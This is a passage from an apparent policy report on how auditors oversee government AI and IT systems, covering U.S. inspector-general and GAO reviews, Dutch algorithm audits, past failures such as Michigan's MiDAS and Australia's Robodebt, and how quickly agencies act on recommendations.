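The inspectors worked remotely from July 2025 to March 2026, interviewing officials and comparing the department's records with federal and departmental rules. They had to use the 2024 inventory because the department did not publish the next one until January 2026, so some of the systems may have changed by the time the report appeared in May. They also could not verify that the inventory was complete, because it relied on the people responsible for each use of AI to report it once a year. This raised the risk of "shadow AI", or tools that employees use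 without the IT department's approval.

The inspectors wrote that dealing with cybersecurity and privacy problems after implementation is "much more difficult and expensive" and exposes the department to unnecessary risk. This is a notable concession from auditors, whose own work mostly takes place after implementation. However, they gave no cost figures, and they were writing about security and privacy, not about whether a model's answers are correct. Some errors in a model's answers only become visible once people use it.

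Besides the new pre-launch process, the department planned a checklist to identify AI in every IT purchase, which the chief AI officer would use to approve or reject the purchase. It expected the checklist to be ready by June 30, 2026, and planned to require an impact assessment for every AI use by September 30. Like VA, the department responded to inspectors' findings about systems already in use mostly by adding pre-launch checks.

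### Staff losses and unlisted tools at the IRS

Any check, before or after launch, needs people to carry it out. In November 2024, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) evaluated AI at the IRS and concluded that the agency should speed up its governance efforts (*Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated*, 2024). Within six months, the IRS had lost many of the employees who could have done that work.

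GAO described the losses in March 2026, after an almost two-year audit requested by two members of the House. Between January and May 2025, the agency's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time, about a tenth of its staff. The team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its employees and contractors. It suspended its quality reviews of the AI inventory and began to accept entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit.

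The IRS's inventory of AI uses grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, of which 49 were in operation and 77 in development. GAO tested the inventory for missing and inconsistent data, and interviewed officials about tools that seemed to be absent. It found problems in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, which makes it hard to judge later whether a system has succeeded.

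The inventory also left out AI that contractors supplied. One company, ID.me, used AI to verify taxpayers' identities, including with biometric technology. The responsible IRS officials were not aware of this, and an agency can't test AI before launch if it doesn't know it has bought it. The inventory also omitted several AI tools that the agency's criminal investigators had for gathering online information to build cases.

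GAO and the IRS disagreed about a model that originally helped select tax returns for research audits. Two other units had since begun using it to choose returns for audits based on the risk of noncompliance, but the inventory still had a single entry for all three uses. GAO argued that the IRS should list each use separately and consider its risks and benefits. IRS officials replied that all three had a similar goal. GAO has the better argument, because a model that works well for one group of taxpayers may work badly for another, and a mistaken choice has different consequences in research than in enforcement.

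In two other uses, AI made fraud-related decisions without a human reviewing them first. One system paused a refund when a return appeared to involve identity theft, and an employee then decided whether to release the money. The other decided whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had previously flagged for possible identity theft. GAO examined how the IRS used and managed AI and whether its inventory was accurate. The audit's scope did not include how often these systems made mistakes, or how often the voice bots and chatbots that handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season did.

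GAO got one error corrected while its audit was still under way. In the fall of 2024, the IRS was using its AI inventory to schedule reviews ahead of an OMB deadline, but some of the deployment dates were wrong. GAO pointed this out and the IRS fixed the dates, which allowed it to review the most urgent systems in time. In February 2026, while GAO's draft report was with the agency for comment, the IRS also adopted a policy that brought back independent expert review of high-impact AI.

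The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations. According to GAO, all eight were still open a month after the report was published, and the IRS's first formal update was due in the fall of 2026. By December 2025, the IRS had implemented only two of 16 recommendations from three GAO reports from 2023 and 2024 that dealt partly with its use of AI.

### Homeland Security and the audits that followed

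The Homeland Security inspector general's audit was the earliest of the four. ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use* reports that the office released it on January 30, 2025, and that it examined how far the department had developed and implemented AI policies. The auditors credited the department with appointing a chief AI officer, issuing guidance and setting up a task force. But they also found 20 areas that needed improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025).

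The main problem was that the department had written an AI strategy but lacked a comprehensive plan for carrying it out. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* attributes this failure to inadequate governance structures and a shortage of resources. The auditors warned that the failure could lead to biased decisions and invasions of privacy.

The department agreed with all 20 recommendations, but the audit came out ten days after President Trump revoked the executive order that much of the government's AI policy was based on. Biometric Update doubted at the time that the new administration would adopt the recommendations.

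GAO had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier in *Law Enforcement Technology*, a report on the technologies the department's law enforcement agencies use to observe people in public places. GAO recommended that the department develop policies for assessing the risk of bias, and that three of its agencies add privacy protections to their technology policies. The department agreed, but GAO noted that Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Secret Service had responded with steps that did not address the recommendations.

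A narrower recommendation can be easier to complete. The State Department's inspector general recommended that the department's refugee bureau set up oversight of the AI it used to review performance reports on its awards. The inspector general has since closed the recommendation as implemented.

On July 2, 2026, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services announced an audit of the department's AI governance. The department uses AI for public health surveillance, fraud detection and administrative work. HHS OIG's *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is meant to determine whether the department has established governance that meets federal and departmental requirements. The office has not announced any findings. Such an audit could establish that nobody checks a fraud model for false accusations, but it would not necessarily count how many such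 accusations it makes. GAO's review of the Defense Department was similarly limited because it relied on project teams' answers to a survey.

### What kinds of failure the auditors found

Most findings in the four main reviews concern either missing records or precautions that the agency had not taken.

| Agency | Missing paperwork | Missing safeguards | Did the auditors test outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
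| VA | No label on notes written with AI | No high-impact safeguards for chat tools in clinical use | No |
| Agriculture | No documented impact reviews for the eight uses sampled | 73 of 82 uses started without an ATO | No |
| IRS | 62 inventory entries with problems, and some tools missing altogether | Reviews of the inventory's quality suspended | No |
| Homeland Security | No comprehensive plan for carrying out the AI strategy | Gaps in privacy and civil liberties compliance | No |

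None of these four reviews tested a system's outputs or produced an error rate, and neither did the Defense Department review. VA's inspectors looked for harm to patients, but the database they searched had no reliable way of recording it. The closest American example of a finding about performance is GAO's conclusion that the Small Business Administration's loan-screening tool relied on existing warning flags and so could miss complex fraud.

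Because of the missing paperwork, neither the department nor a reader of the inspectors' report can tell which of the 73 systems at Agriculture are secure and which are dangerous. The missing paperwork can be a minor problem, since some of the systems may be secure and an official may have considered whether a tool was high-impact without writing it down. An audit that didn't look for faulty outputs also can't show that the outputs are good.

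Auditors have reasonable grounds for concentrating on documents. They can check 82 systems for an authorization in the time it might take to test a few of them properly. Missing safeguards are also worth reporting before anyone is hurt, and an auditor who waited for proof of harm would be criticized. But an agency can satisfy the auditors by producing documents, and its systems could still make serious mistakes that the next document review would not find.

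### What testing a system would involve

VA's inspectors had most of what they needed for a simple test. They could have run the 56 shared note-writing prompts on transcripts of simulated appointments and asked clinicians to compare each draft with its transcript.

Such a test would not have to be very large. Suppose that 1.5 percent of the sentences in AI-written notes contain a fabrication, as in the study the inspectors cited. The chance that a random sample of n sentences contains no fabrications is:

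0.985ⁿ

With 200 sentences, the reviewers would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fabrication. To estimate the fabrication rate to within half a percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, they would need about 2,300 sentences. These figures assume that the reviewers recognize every fabrication and that the sentences are independent of one another. Errors probably cluster in particular notes, so the sample should draw on many appointments.

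This kind of test would show how the tools perform under controlled conditions, but not what ends up in patients' records. Some clinicians correct the drafts carefully, and others may write worse prompts than the ones their colleagues chose to share. To measure the errors that reach patients, the inspectors would have to sample real notes that clinicians wrote with AI. That would be the most useful test, but VA can't identify those notes because they aren't labeled.

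### The Dutch audits of individual algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) selects algorithms that the government is using and examines each one, a more direct approach than its American counterparts have taken. Because the government had no basic requirements for algorithms, the Court developed its own in 2021 in consultation with government organizations. Its framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and includes ethical questions in all four areas.

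In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*. The Court chose algorithms that greatly affected people or businesses and seemed most likely to have problems. They ranged from simple decision trees to an image recognition system and a model that learns from data. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

| What the algorithm does | Met the requirements? | Main problems |
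|---|---|---|
| Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Yes | None |
| Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Yes | None |
| Helps check that welfare payments are correct | Yes | None |
| Assesses applications for rent allowance | No | Weak IT controls |
| Assesses applications for state pensions | No | Weak IT controls |
| Assesses applications for COVID-19 business support | No | Weak IT controls |
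| Checks the quality of passport photographs | No | The agency could not verify that it judged photographs correctly |
| Searches for migrants who have already registered | No | No agreement with the supplier on who was responsible for what |
| Predicts where and when crime is likely | No | Police did not check for bias |

These results are more useful than a general finding that a department should improve its governance. A minister can see which algorithm has which problem, and the three algorithms that passed are evidence that agencies can meet the requirements. Six of the nine organizations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data, a specific fault they could correct. But the Court warned in its full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), that it had chosen the algorithms for their risk, so the results don't show that two-thirds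 of all government algorithms fail.

The Dutch Court got closer to the systems than the American auditors did, but most of its published conclusions still concern how well each organization controlled its algorithm rather than measured performance. Its main conclusion about bias is that organizations did not check for it, rather than an estimate of how many people the algorithms treated unfairly. The passport office, for example, could not verify its system's judgments, and the Court warned that this could lead to discrimination.

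The Court can't force an agency to make changes either. The state secretary for digitization promised to work with the organizations on the shortcomings, but the Court called the responses from the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The Court also cautioned against switching algorithms off too readily. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

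In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organizations about their AI. They reported 433 past and present systems and said they had not weighed the risks against the opportunities for more than half of them. Only 5 percent of the systems were in the public algorithm register. The Court's report, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), adds that organizations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. The VA's chat tools are an American example of how much can depend on that classification.

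The Court still examines individual algorithms, but only three a year, according to a letter to parliament from the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). At that rate, examining 433 systems would take about 144 years. The Court doesn't need to examine them all, since many are experimental or low-risk, but direct audits can't be the only check on most government AI.

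Other Dutch inspectors have found faults in the algorithms themselves. In February 2026, justice ministry inspectors reported on the tools the probation service used to assess offenders' risk of reoffending. The tools were full of errors, according to the headline of DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

In May 2026 the Court reported on iTrechter, a police system that analyzes data from sensors such as license plate cameras. The police define "profiles" of patterns that may indicate a crime, and the system alerts officers when a vehicle fits one. The Court checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them fully or partly. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* attributes much of this to checks made before the police use a profile. Several police departments consider whether the profile is lawful and suitable,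 and a public prosecutor must approve it. The Court concluded that these checks help the police discover many risks in time. Profiles also expire after a year at most.

The Court also found that the police had not carried out the legally required data protection impact assessment for iTrechter as a whole, and that they had been trying for five years to replace its outdated software. The highway team that the Court studied did not track what happened after an alert, so the police could not determine how many alerts officers had acted on or how many of those had led to a positive result.

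## Did audits catch earlier government IT failures in time?

Auditors have examined government AI for only a few years, too short a time to show whether they catch serious failures early. But they have examined other government computer systems for decades. Four well-known failures show how long auditors took to warn of a problem and how long governments took to correct it. Two were in U.S. federal systems, one was in Michigan and one was in Australia. All four systems ran mostly on ordinary programmed rules, but the Michigan and Australian systems made decisions about benefits, a use that OMB now presumes to be high-impact when it involves AI.

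### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov opened on October 1, 2013, to let people in 36 states compare and buy private health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) managed the project, and contractors built the site. GAO audited the preparations from February to June 2013 at the request of three senior members of Congress.

GAO published *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2013) on June 19, 104 days before the launch. The report credits CMS with completing many tasks but warns that some work was behind schedule and that critical steps remained, including final testing with other agencies and the states. GAO wrote that it "cannot yet be determined" whether CMS's efforts would ensure a smooth opening. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, replied that it was confident the marketplaces would be working in every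 state on October 1.

The warning was correct but mild. GAO made no recommendations, so CMS had nothing specific to carry out. GAO also relied largely on CMS's own documents and on a form where CMS reported the percentage of each task it had finished. An audit based on managers' estimates will overstate progress if those estimates are too optimistic.

Consultants who had examined the work itself were much more alarmed. HHS OIG's *HealthCare.gov* (2016) counts 18 detailed written warnings that CMS received between July 2011 and July 2013. Eleven came from TurningPoint Global Solutions, a firm CMS had hired to assess progress. In April 2013 the firm listed inadequate capacity planning for the website among the project's ten greatest risks. CMS gave TurningPoint's reports only to technical staff, and recommendations from another consulting firm, McKinsey, only to senior officials. The summary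 of GAO's report, published two months after TurningPoint's list, does not mention capacity.

The upfront checks did not stop the launch either. CMS never completed an end-to-end test of the site because the parts arrived too late. On September 24, its chief information security officer warned that the main system had not had enough security testing. Three days later, the head of CMS signed an interim authorization to operate, which let the system run for six months while the agency finished the tests. A limited test had also shown that the site could handle far fewer simultaneous users than planned, and CMS had asked a contractor to double the computing capacity within 72 hours.

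On launch day the site had 250,000 simultaneous users, five times the number CMS had expected. Outages began within two hours, and only six people managed to choose a plan that day. The first bottleneck was the system that created accounts and verified identities. Once engineers got past it, they found more serious coding problems in the marketplace behind it.

Millions of people could see this failure and the press covered it every day, so no audit was needed to discover it. CMS brought in outside experts and had the site working for large numbers of users by December 1. By the end of the first enrollment period, 5.4 million people had selected a plan. The inspector general released the case study on February 23, 2016, according to Senate testimony (HHS OIG, 2016). That was almost 29 months after the launch, too late to help repair the site, though the study could still help with later projects.

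### The Veterans Affairs health record

The failure of VA's new electronic health record was much harder to see. VA first used the system on October 24, 2020, at the Mann-Grandstaff medical center in Spokane, Washington. The supplier was Cerner, which Oracle later bought.

VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) explains how the system lost doctors' orders. Clinicians ordering a test or an appointment chose a destination from a menu, but some destinations did not match the type of order. When a clinician chose one of these, the system sent the order to an "unknown queue" that clinicians did not know existed. The clinician received no alert, and the order appeared to have gone through. VA's old record system would not have let the clinician sign such an order.

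A staff member reported lost orders on October 28, four days after the launch. By June 2021 the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders. VA's patient safety specialists visited the hospital in May 2021 and ranked the queue of undelivered orders among the three most serious of 60 safety concerns. Staff then assessed 1,286 events and found that 149 had harmed patients: two caused major harm, 52 moderate harm and 95 minor harm. In one of the major cases, a psychiatric follow-up order for a homeless patient at risk of suicide went to the queue, and nobody scheduled the appointment. The patient later called a crisis line and had to be hospitalized.

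The inspector general's report appeared on July 14, 2022, about 21 months after the launch. VA staff had found the fault and counted the injuries well before that. The inspectors mainly contributed by checking what VA's leaders were saying about it. In April 2022 the executive in charge of the program had told Congress there was no evidence that the system had harmed any patients, although VA's health care staff had informed senior leaders of the harm in late 2021. In June the same executive told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but they checked that morning and found 522.

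VA's deputy secretary disputed the report, blaming most unfilled orders on human error and objecting that about 77 percent of the orders in the queue were radiology studies that should not have counted as unfilled. The inspectors replied that radiology staff still had to deal with each of those orders, and that the system's design let clinicians sign orders it could not deliver. The deputy secretary agreed with both recommendations, but the inspectors found the plans for carrying them out inadequate and left the recommendations open.

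The inspector general had also examined the project before it went live. A U.S. Senate hearing record lists an April 2020 review of the hospital's access to care and the new system's capabilities during the transition. That review could not have found the unknown queue in operation, because the queue was not switched on in the federal version of the software until May 2020. In March 2022 the inspectors published three more reports on the Spokane hospital, including VA OIG (2022), which found weaknesses in how VA tracked and resolved problems that staff reported.

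VA might have caught the fault before launch by sending a trial order to each destination on the menu and checking that it arrived. The inspectors found no evidence that Cerner had given VA usable information about the queue, but testers would not have needed it to run this check.

VA OIG (2024) told a House committee that VA's leaders knew in 2021 that users were struggling with the system but still chose to install it at four more medical centers. In April 2023 VA halted further installations, except at a North Chicago hospital it runs jointly with the Defense Department. Clinicians and members of Congress had also been complaining for years, so the auditors deserve only part of the credit for the pause. VA announced in 2025 that installations would resume at four Michigan hospitals in April 2026 and reach 13 new sites by the end of that year.

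The lost orders at least left a record, so staff could look for the patients affected. They could not do the same for patients affected by a faulty note from VA's AI chat tools.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud, partly because of an earlier audit. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the state's Auditor General had found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency was also deep in debt after the 2008 recession. The audit had identified a real weakness, but it put pressure on the agency to accuse more people, and no comparable finding addressed the risk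 of false accusations.

The most detailed account of how the system worked is in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, an opinion that summarizes the allegations of people who sued over it:

1. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records. It took a person's income for a whole quarter and spread it evenly over every week, even if the person had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them.
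2. If the figures did not match, the system sent a questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. It often used an online account that the person no longer checked.
3. If the person did not reply, or chose certain multiple-choice answers, the system recorded a finding of deliberate fraud.
4. The agency then demanded the benefits back, along with a penalty of four times the amount. It could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

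The first step alone could make an honest person look guilty. If someone earned $6,500 in the first seven weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost their job and claimed benefits, the system would calculate an income of $500 for every week, including the six in which they earned nothing. The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals court decision in the same case, confirms that failing to return the questionnaire led to a finding of fraud.

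Claimants, their advocates, lawyers and a local television station exposed the problem. Lawsuits began in 2015. That August, 22 months after the launch, the agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone. The Michigan Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016) did not appear until the following February, 28 months after the launch.

The audit was late, but it measured how well the system performed, which most recent audits of federal AI don't do. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), administrative judges upheld the agency in only 8 percent of the fraud cases that reached them and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the figure is not an error rate for all accusations, but it was a clear sign of trouble. The backlog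 of appeals also peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. An auditor who looked at these records a year earlier could have warned of the problem while the system was still making decisions alone.

The agency agreed with the findings and said it had already made or started most of the changes. FOX 17 (2016) reported in April that a second audit found the agency still needed to explain its accusations better.

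The agency itself worked out how many accusations were wrong. An early state review produced the widely quoted error rate of 93 percent. The people suing in federal court credited that figure to the Auditor General, but Courthouse News attributes it to a state review released in December, before they filed their suit. The complete results came in August 2017, in Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

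| How the agency decided the case | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85 percent | about 34,200 |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent | about 9,900 |

The agency pointed out that most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not meant to commit fraud. The system had correctly identified those overpayments, but its mistaken fraud findings brought the heavy penalties. Cases that an investigator reviewed had a much lower reversal rate, but investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the table does not show how much human review helped. Human review was still a poor safeguard, since the agency later reversed almost half of the findings that investigators had reviewed.

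The agency made about 1,550 computer-only findings a month that it later reversed. If it had waited for the Auditor General's report before changing the system, and the rate had stayed the same, it would have made about 9,000 more.

Repayment took much longer. The agency announced refunds of more than $20.8 million in 2017, but some people had already lost their homes or gone bankrupt. A class action that began in 2015 went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice, according to the State of Michigan (2022), before the two sides settled. A judge approved the $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, more than ten years after the launch. Michigan also passed a law forbidding the agency to find fraud solely because a computer flagged a discrepancy, the kind of upfront rule the state lacked in 2013.

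### Australia's Robodebt

Australia used much the same arithmetic on a larger scale. From July 2015, its Department of Human Services compared the income benefit recipients had reported with their annual income in tax office records. Where it had no better information, it divided the annual figure evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and treated any difference as a debt. The recipient then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The department automated most of this work in 2016, and by the end of the year the Australian press was widely reporting complaints about "Robodebt".

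The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017 and published a report in April. The Ombudsman criticized confusing letters and poor support for people who received them, and recommended improvements to both. But the report did not settle whether the law allowed the department to create a debt by averaging someone's income. The department accepted the recommendations and kept the scheme running. The government cited the report in its defense.

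Averaging was unlawful when the department had no other proof of a debt. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had advised in 2014 that the proposal did not fit the legislation. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the scheme's origins and legal basis. The Ombudsman's report therefore falsely reassured the public when the government could have stopped the scheme relatively cheaply.

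In March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman reported, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals correctly ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish such decisions, so the ruling helped only the person who had brought the case. In November 2019, with a test case about to succeed in the Federal Court, the government stopped relying on averaging alone. In May 2020, it promised to repay A$721 million on 470,000 debts.

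### How long the warnings took

The table counts the delays from the first sign of harm, rounded to whole months.

| | HealthCare.gov | VA health record | Michigan | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went into use | October 1, 2013 | October 24, 2020 | October 2013 | July 2015 |
| First sign of harm | October 1, 2013 | October 28, 2020 | October 2013 | July 2015 |
| First relevant audit report | June 19, 2013 | July 14, 2022 | February 5, 2016 | April 2017 |
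| Main correction | December 1, 2013 | April 2023 (expansion paused) | August 2015 | November 2019 |
| From harm to audit report | 104 days early | 21 months late | 28 months late | 21 months late |
| From harm to correction | 2 months | 30 months | 22 months | 52 months |
| Who exposed the fault first | Consultants, then users | Hospital staff | Claimants, lawyers and journalists | Recipients, a tribunal member and journalists |

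Some of these dates depend on a judgment. For Michigan and Australia, the date of first harm is the month when the agency began issuing findings or debts by the faulty method. Measuring Robodebt from its 2016 automated version instead would shorten the delay before the Ombudsman's report from 21 months to about nine. The 2023 pause at VA stopped the system from spreading but did not by itself repair the queue. Oracle Cerner had removed the mismatched destinations in September 2021 and added an alert in February 2022, but a VA leader considered these fixes inadequate in May 2022.

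Only GAO's report on HealthCare.gov came before the harm. The VA and Michigan audits described the faults correctly, but other people had already found them, and the Ombudsman missed the most important problem. The three late reports took 21 to 28 months, so the 20 months assumed in the earlier worked example was, if anything, slightly too short.

How quickly a failure was corrected depended more on who could see it than on the auditors. HealthCare.gov's users included journalists and members of Congress, and the site was the president's most important domestic project. Michigan's agency accused people one at a time, by letter or through an online account. Many of them assumed at first that the mistake was their own, and others could not afford a lawyer. An AI system that wrongly rejects or flags individual applicants would also fail without much public notice.

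Michigan's and Australia's failures also show that what an audit finds depends on what the auditors set out to check. Michigan's earlier auditors checked whether the agency was collecting enough money, and Australia's Ombudsman concentrated on whether the department treated people fairly and explained itself well. Neither established whether the accusations were true. In either country, caseworkers could have exposed the problem with the averaging method by checking people's actual weekly earnings in a sample of a few hundred cases.

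### Failures that never happened

These four cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often audits succeed. Suppose auditors examined 100 troubled projects and got 90 repaired in time. A researcher who studied only the ten failures would find a late or ineffective audit in every one and might conclude that auditing was useless. The repaired projects would attract little attention, and even a careful researcher would struggle to prove that they would have failed without the audit.

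A few successes are well documented, including the end of SBInet, a "virtual fence" of cameras, radar and sensors that the Department of Homeland Security began building along the Mexican border in 2006. From 2008 onward, GAO reported that the project was behind schedule, poorly tested and shrinking in scope, and in 2010 it urged the department to reconsider whether the system was worth the money. The department froze most of the funding in March 2010 and canceled the project in January 2011, after spending about $1 billion to cover 53 miles of the border in Arizona. Years of audit findings had given the department reasons to stop before it extended the system along the rest of the border, though others had also criticized the project and the department had begun its own reassessment.

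The IRS's program to replace its old computers was troubled but eventually repaired. GAO put it on its High Risk List in 1995. The list, updated every two years, covers government activities that are especially vulnerable to waste, fraud and mismanagement or need major reform. GAO removed the program in 2013, after the IRS had improved how it managed its projects and begun to deliver working parts of the new system. The auditors followed the same program for 18 years, far longer than most AI systems stay unchanged.

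The fastest success was the response to the Year 2000 problem, in which old programs that stored only two digits of the year could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. GAO added the problem to its high-risk list in 1997, published guides to help agencies find and test affected systems, and reported repeatedly on which agencies were falling behind. The new year brought few serious disruptions, and GAO took the problem off the list in 2001. It is hard to separate GAO's contribution from that of the White House, Congress and thousands of programmers. Conditions were also unusually favorable because everyone knew what the fault was and exactly when it would strike, so auditors could check the repairs before any harm occurred.

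Auditors examined SBInet and the Year 2000 problem while agencies were still building or repairing the systems, and the agencies could act on the findings before many people depended on the result. That was mostly not true of the four failures. GAO also audited HealthCare.gov during development, but its report was too late and too cautious to change the plan. The two successes therefore support audits during development at least as much as audits after launch.

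### Decades on the High Risk List

Most federal IT problems have lasted much longer than the Year 2000 scare. GAO's High Risk List as of June 2026 still includes three broad areas of federal computing:

| Area | On the list since | Years by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department business systems modernization | 1995 | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 1997 | 29 |
| Management of IT acquisitions and operations | 2015 | 11 |

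The list also includes VA health care, which GAO added in 2015, and the national unemployment insurance system, which it added in 2022. GAO has removed 29 areas since it began the list in 1990, so a listing is not necessarily permanent.

A long stay on the list shows that decades of repeated findings have not been enough to make federal IT reliably well managed. It does not prove that the audits failed, because each of these areas covers thousands of systems and agencies keep starting new projects with new problems. An area can therefore remain at high risk even if agencies repair many individual systems. In its 2025 review of the subject, GAO listed nine critical actions that the government still needed to take, grouped under three challenges: overseeing IT portfolios, buying and developing systems well, and building a capable workforce.

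A law did not fix the oversight problem either. The Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act of 2014 requires agencies to review their IT portfolios every year with the federal chief information officer, who works at OMB. In November 2024 GAO reported that OMB and the agencies were not fully meeting this requirement. OMB said it had folded the reviews into its existing budget process because of tight budgets and a growing workload. GAO replied that this did not satisfy the law and recommended that OMB hold the required reviews. OMB neither agreed nor disagreed, and GAO lists the recommendation as open.

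Congress and the public can also follow major projects on the IT Dashboard, a website that OMB launched in 2009. It shows how each agency's chief information officer rates the risk of the agency's major IT investments. A bad rating is supposed to prompt someone to step in before the project fails, so the Dashboard is useful only if the ratings are honest and well informed.

GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2016) covers 17 agencies, which used various methods to rate the risk of their IT investments. GAO assessed 95 investments itself and rated 60 of them riskier than the agencies had.

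These ratings have the same weakness as the labels in the AI inventories, because the agency responsible for a project also decides how risky it looks to outsiders. A congressional committee that sees a reassuring rating has little reason to ask for an audit. Two days before HealthCare.gov opened, its managers were still telling the White House that the site would be ready.

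## How often do agencies act on recommendations, and how fast?

An audit finding protects people only once the agency acts on it. Agencies eventually carry out about three-quarters of GAO's recommendations, but a typical one probably takes more than two years. Agencies have been much slower with the 35 AI recommendations that GAO made to civilian agencies in December 2023.

### The government-wide rate

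By September 30, 2025, agencies had implemented 77 percent of the recommendations GAO made in fiscal year 2020, short of GAO's 80 percent target, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal year 2025. Rates vary by agency, and NASA's was 72 percent, according to a 2026 letter from GAO to NASA's administrator that NASA Watch quotes.

The share of recommendations that GAO reported as implemented rose from 70 percent to 77 percent in a year because GAO began counting what agencies had done after five years instead of four. Both figures cover the same recommendations, from fiscal year 2020, so the increase doesn't show a recovery. The sets from the four previous years had each reached 75 to 77 percent after four years, so agencies took about a year longer to get as far with this one. GAO attributes the delay to government problems that have become more complex and often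 involve several agencies.

GAO also publishes a different figure of 77 percent. Since 2011 it has listed ways for the government to reduce duplication between programs, cut costs or raise revenue. As of March 2026, according to GAO, Congress and agencies had addressed 1,662 of the 2,148 items, including 124 addressed only partly. Because the list mixes items from 2011 with items from 2026, the figure can't show how quickly agencies respond to an audit.

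### What "implemented" means

GAO, not the agency, decides whether a recommendation has been implemented. GAO staff must update each recommendation's status at least once a year. They may interview officials, ask for documents, search the agency's databases or consult its inspector general. A senior executive and GAO's quality assurance office then review any recommendation that the staff want to mark as implemented.

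GAO does not close a recommendation on the agency's word alone. In June 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency told GAO that it had updated its AI use case inventory, but it did not supply the inventory, so GAO left the recommendation open.

The official rate understates how much agencies do in response to audits because GAO gives no credit for partial work. In one AI recommendation, GAO asked the Office of Personnel Management, which sets personnel policy for the civil service, to create or update a job category for AI work, estimate how many AI positions each agency had and forecast future numbers. By May 2024, the office had finished the estimate and the forecast but not the job category, so the recommendation stayed open.

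In other ways, the rate can overstate progress. An agency can implement a recommendation to write a plan without improving any system, and its work may not last. For example, GAO closed its recommendation for an AI policy roadmap because of an executive order that President Trump later revoked.

Recommendations can also close without anyone acting on them. For example, GAO closes a recommendation to Congress as "no longer valid" when circumstances have made it irrelevant. *Recommendations for Congress* (GAO, 2026) reports that nearly 80 percent of GAO's more than 1,150 recommendations to Congress since 2000 are closed, but that figure can include recommendations Congress never adopted. The 77 percent figure for agencies counts only implemented recommendations. The other 23 percent could include refusals, unfinished work and recommendations that became irrelevant.

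### How long a typical recommendation takes

The five-year rate gives a rough idea of speed if one assumes that agencies implement the same fraction of the remaining recommendations every month. After 60 months, 23 percent remain. The share that agencies have implemented after t months is then:

1 − 0.23^(t/60)

This share reaches one half at about 28 months.

| Months since GAO made the recommendations | Share implemented | Number out of 35 |
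|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 percent | 9 |
| 19 | 37 percent | 13 |
| 28 | 50 percent | 17 or 18 |
| 36 | 59 percent | 20 or 21 |
| 60 | 77 percent | 27 |

The assumption of a constant rate fits the recommendations from fiscal year 2020 well. Agencies had implemented 70 percent of them after four years, and a constant rate would have brought that to 78 percent after five, close to the actual 77. GAO's longer record fits less well, because on average the share rose only from 70 to 74 percent in the fifth year. If agencies usually slow down that much, they must implement more of the recommendations early, and the typical delay is shorter than 28 months. But few agencies can finish anything in the first weeks after a report, which would make the delay longer.

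"Five years" is also approximate, because the recommendations from fiscal year 2020 were between five and six years old on September 30, 2025. If their average age was five and a half years, the median rises to about 31 months and the expected number after 19 months falls from 13 to 12.

The earlier example of a faulty benefits system assumed the agency would need 24 months to act on the auditors' report. If it took 28 months, the fault would affect 19,200 people instead of 17,600. However, the median covers both urgent repairs and recommendations to write a plan, and an agency would presumably finish an urgent repair faster.

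### What happened to the 35 AI recommendations

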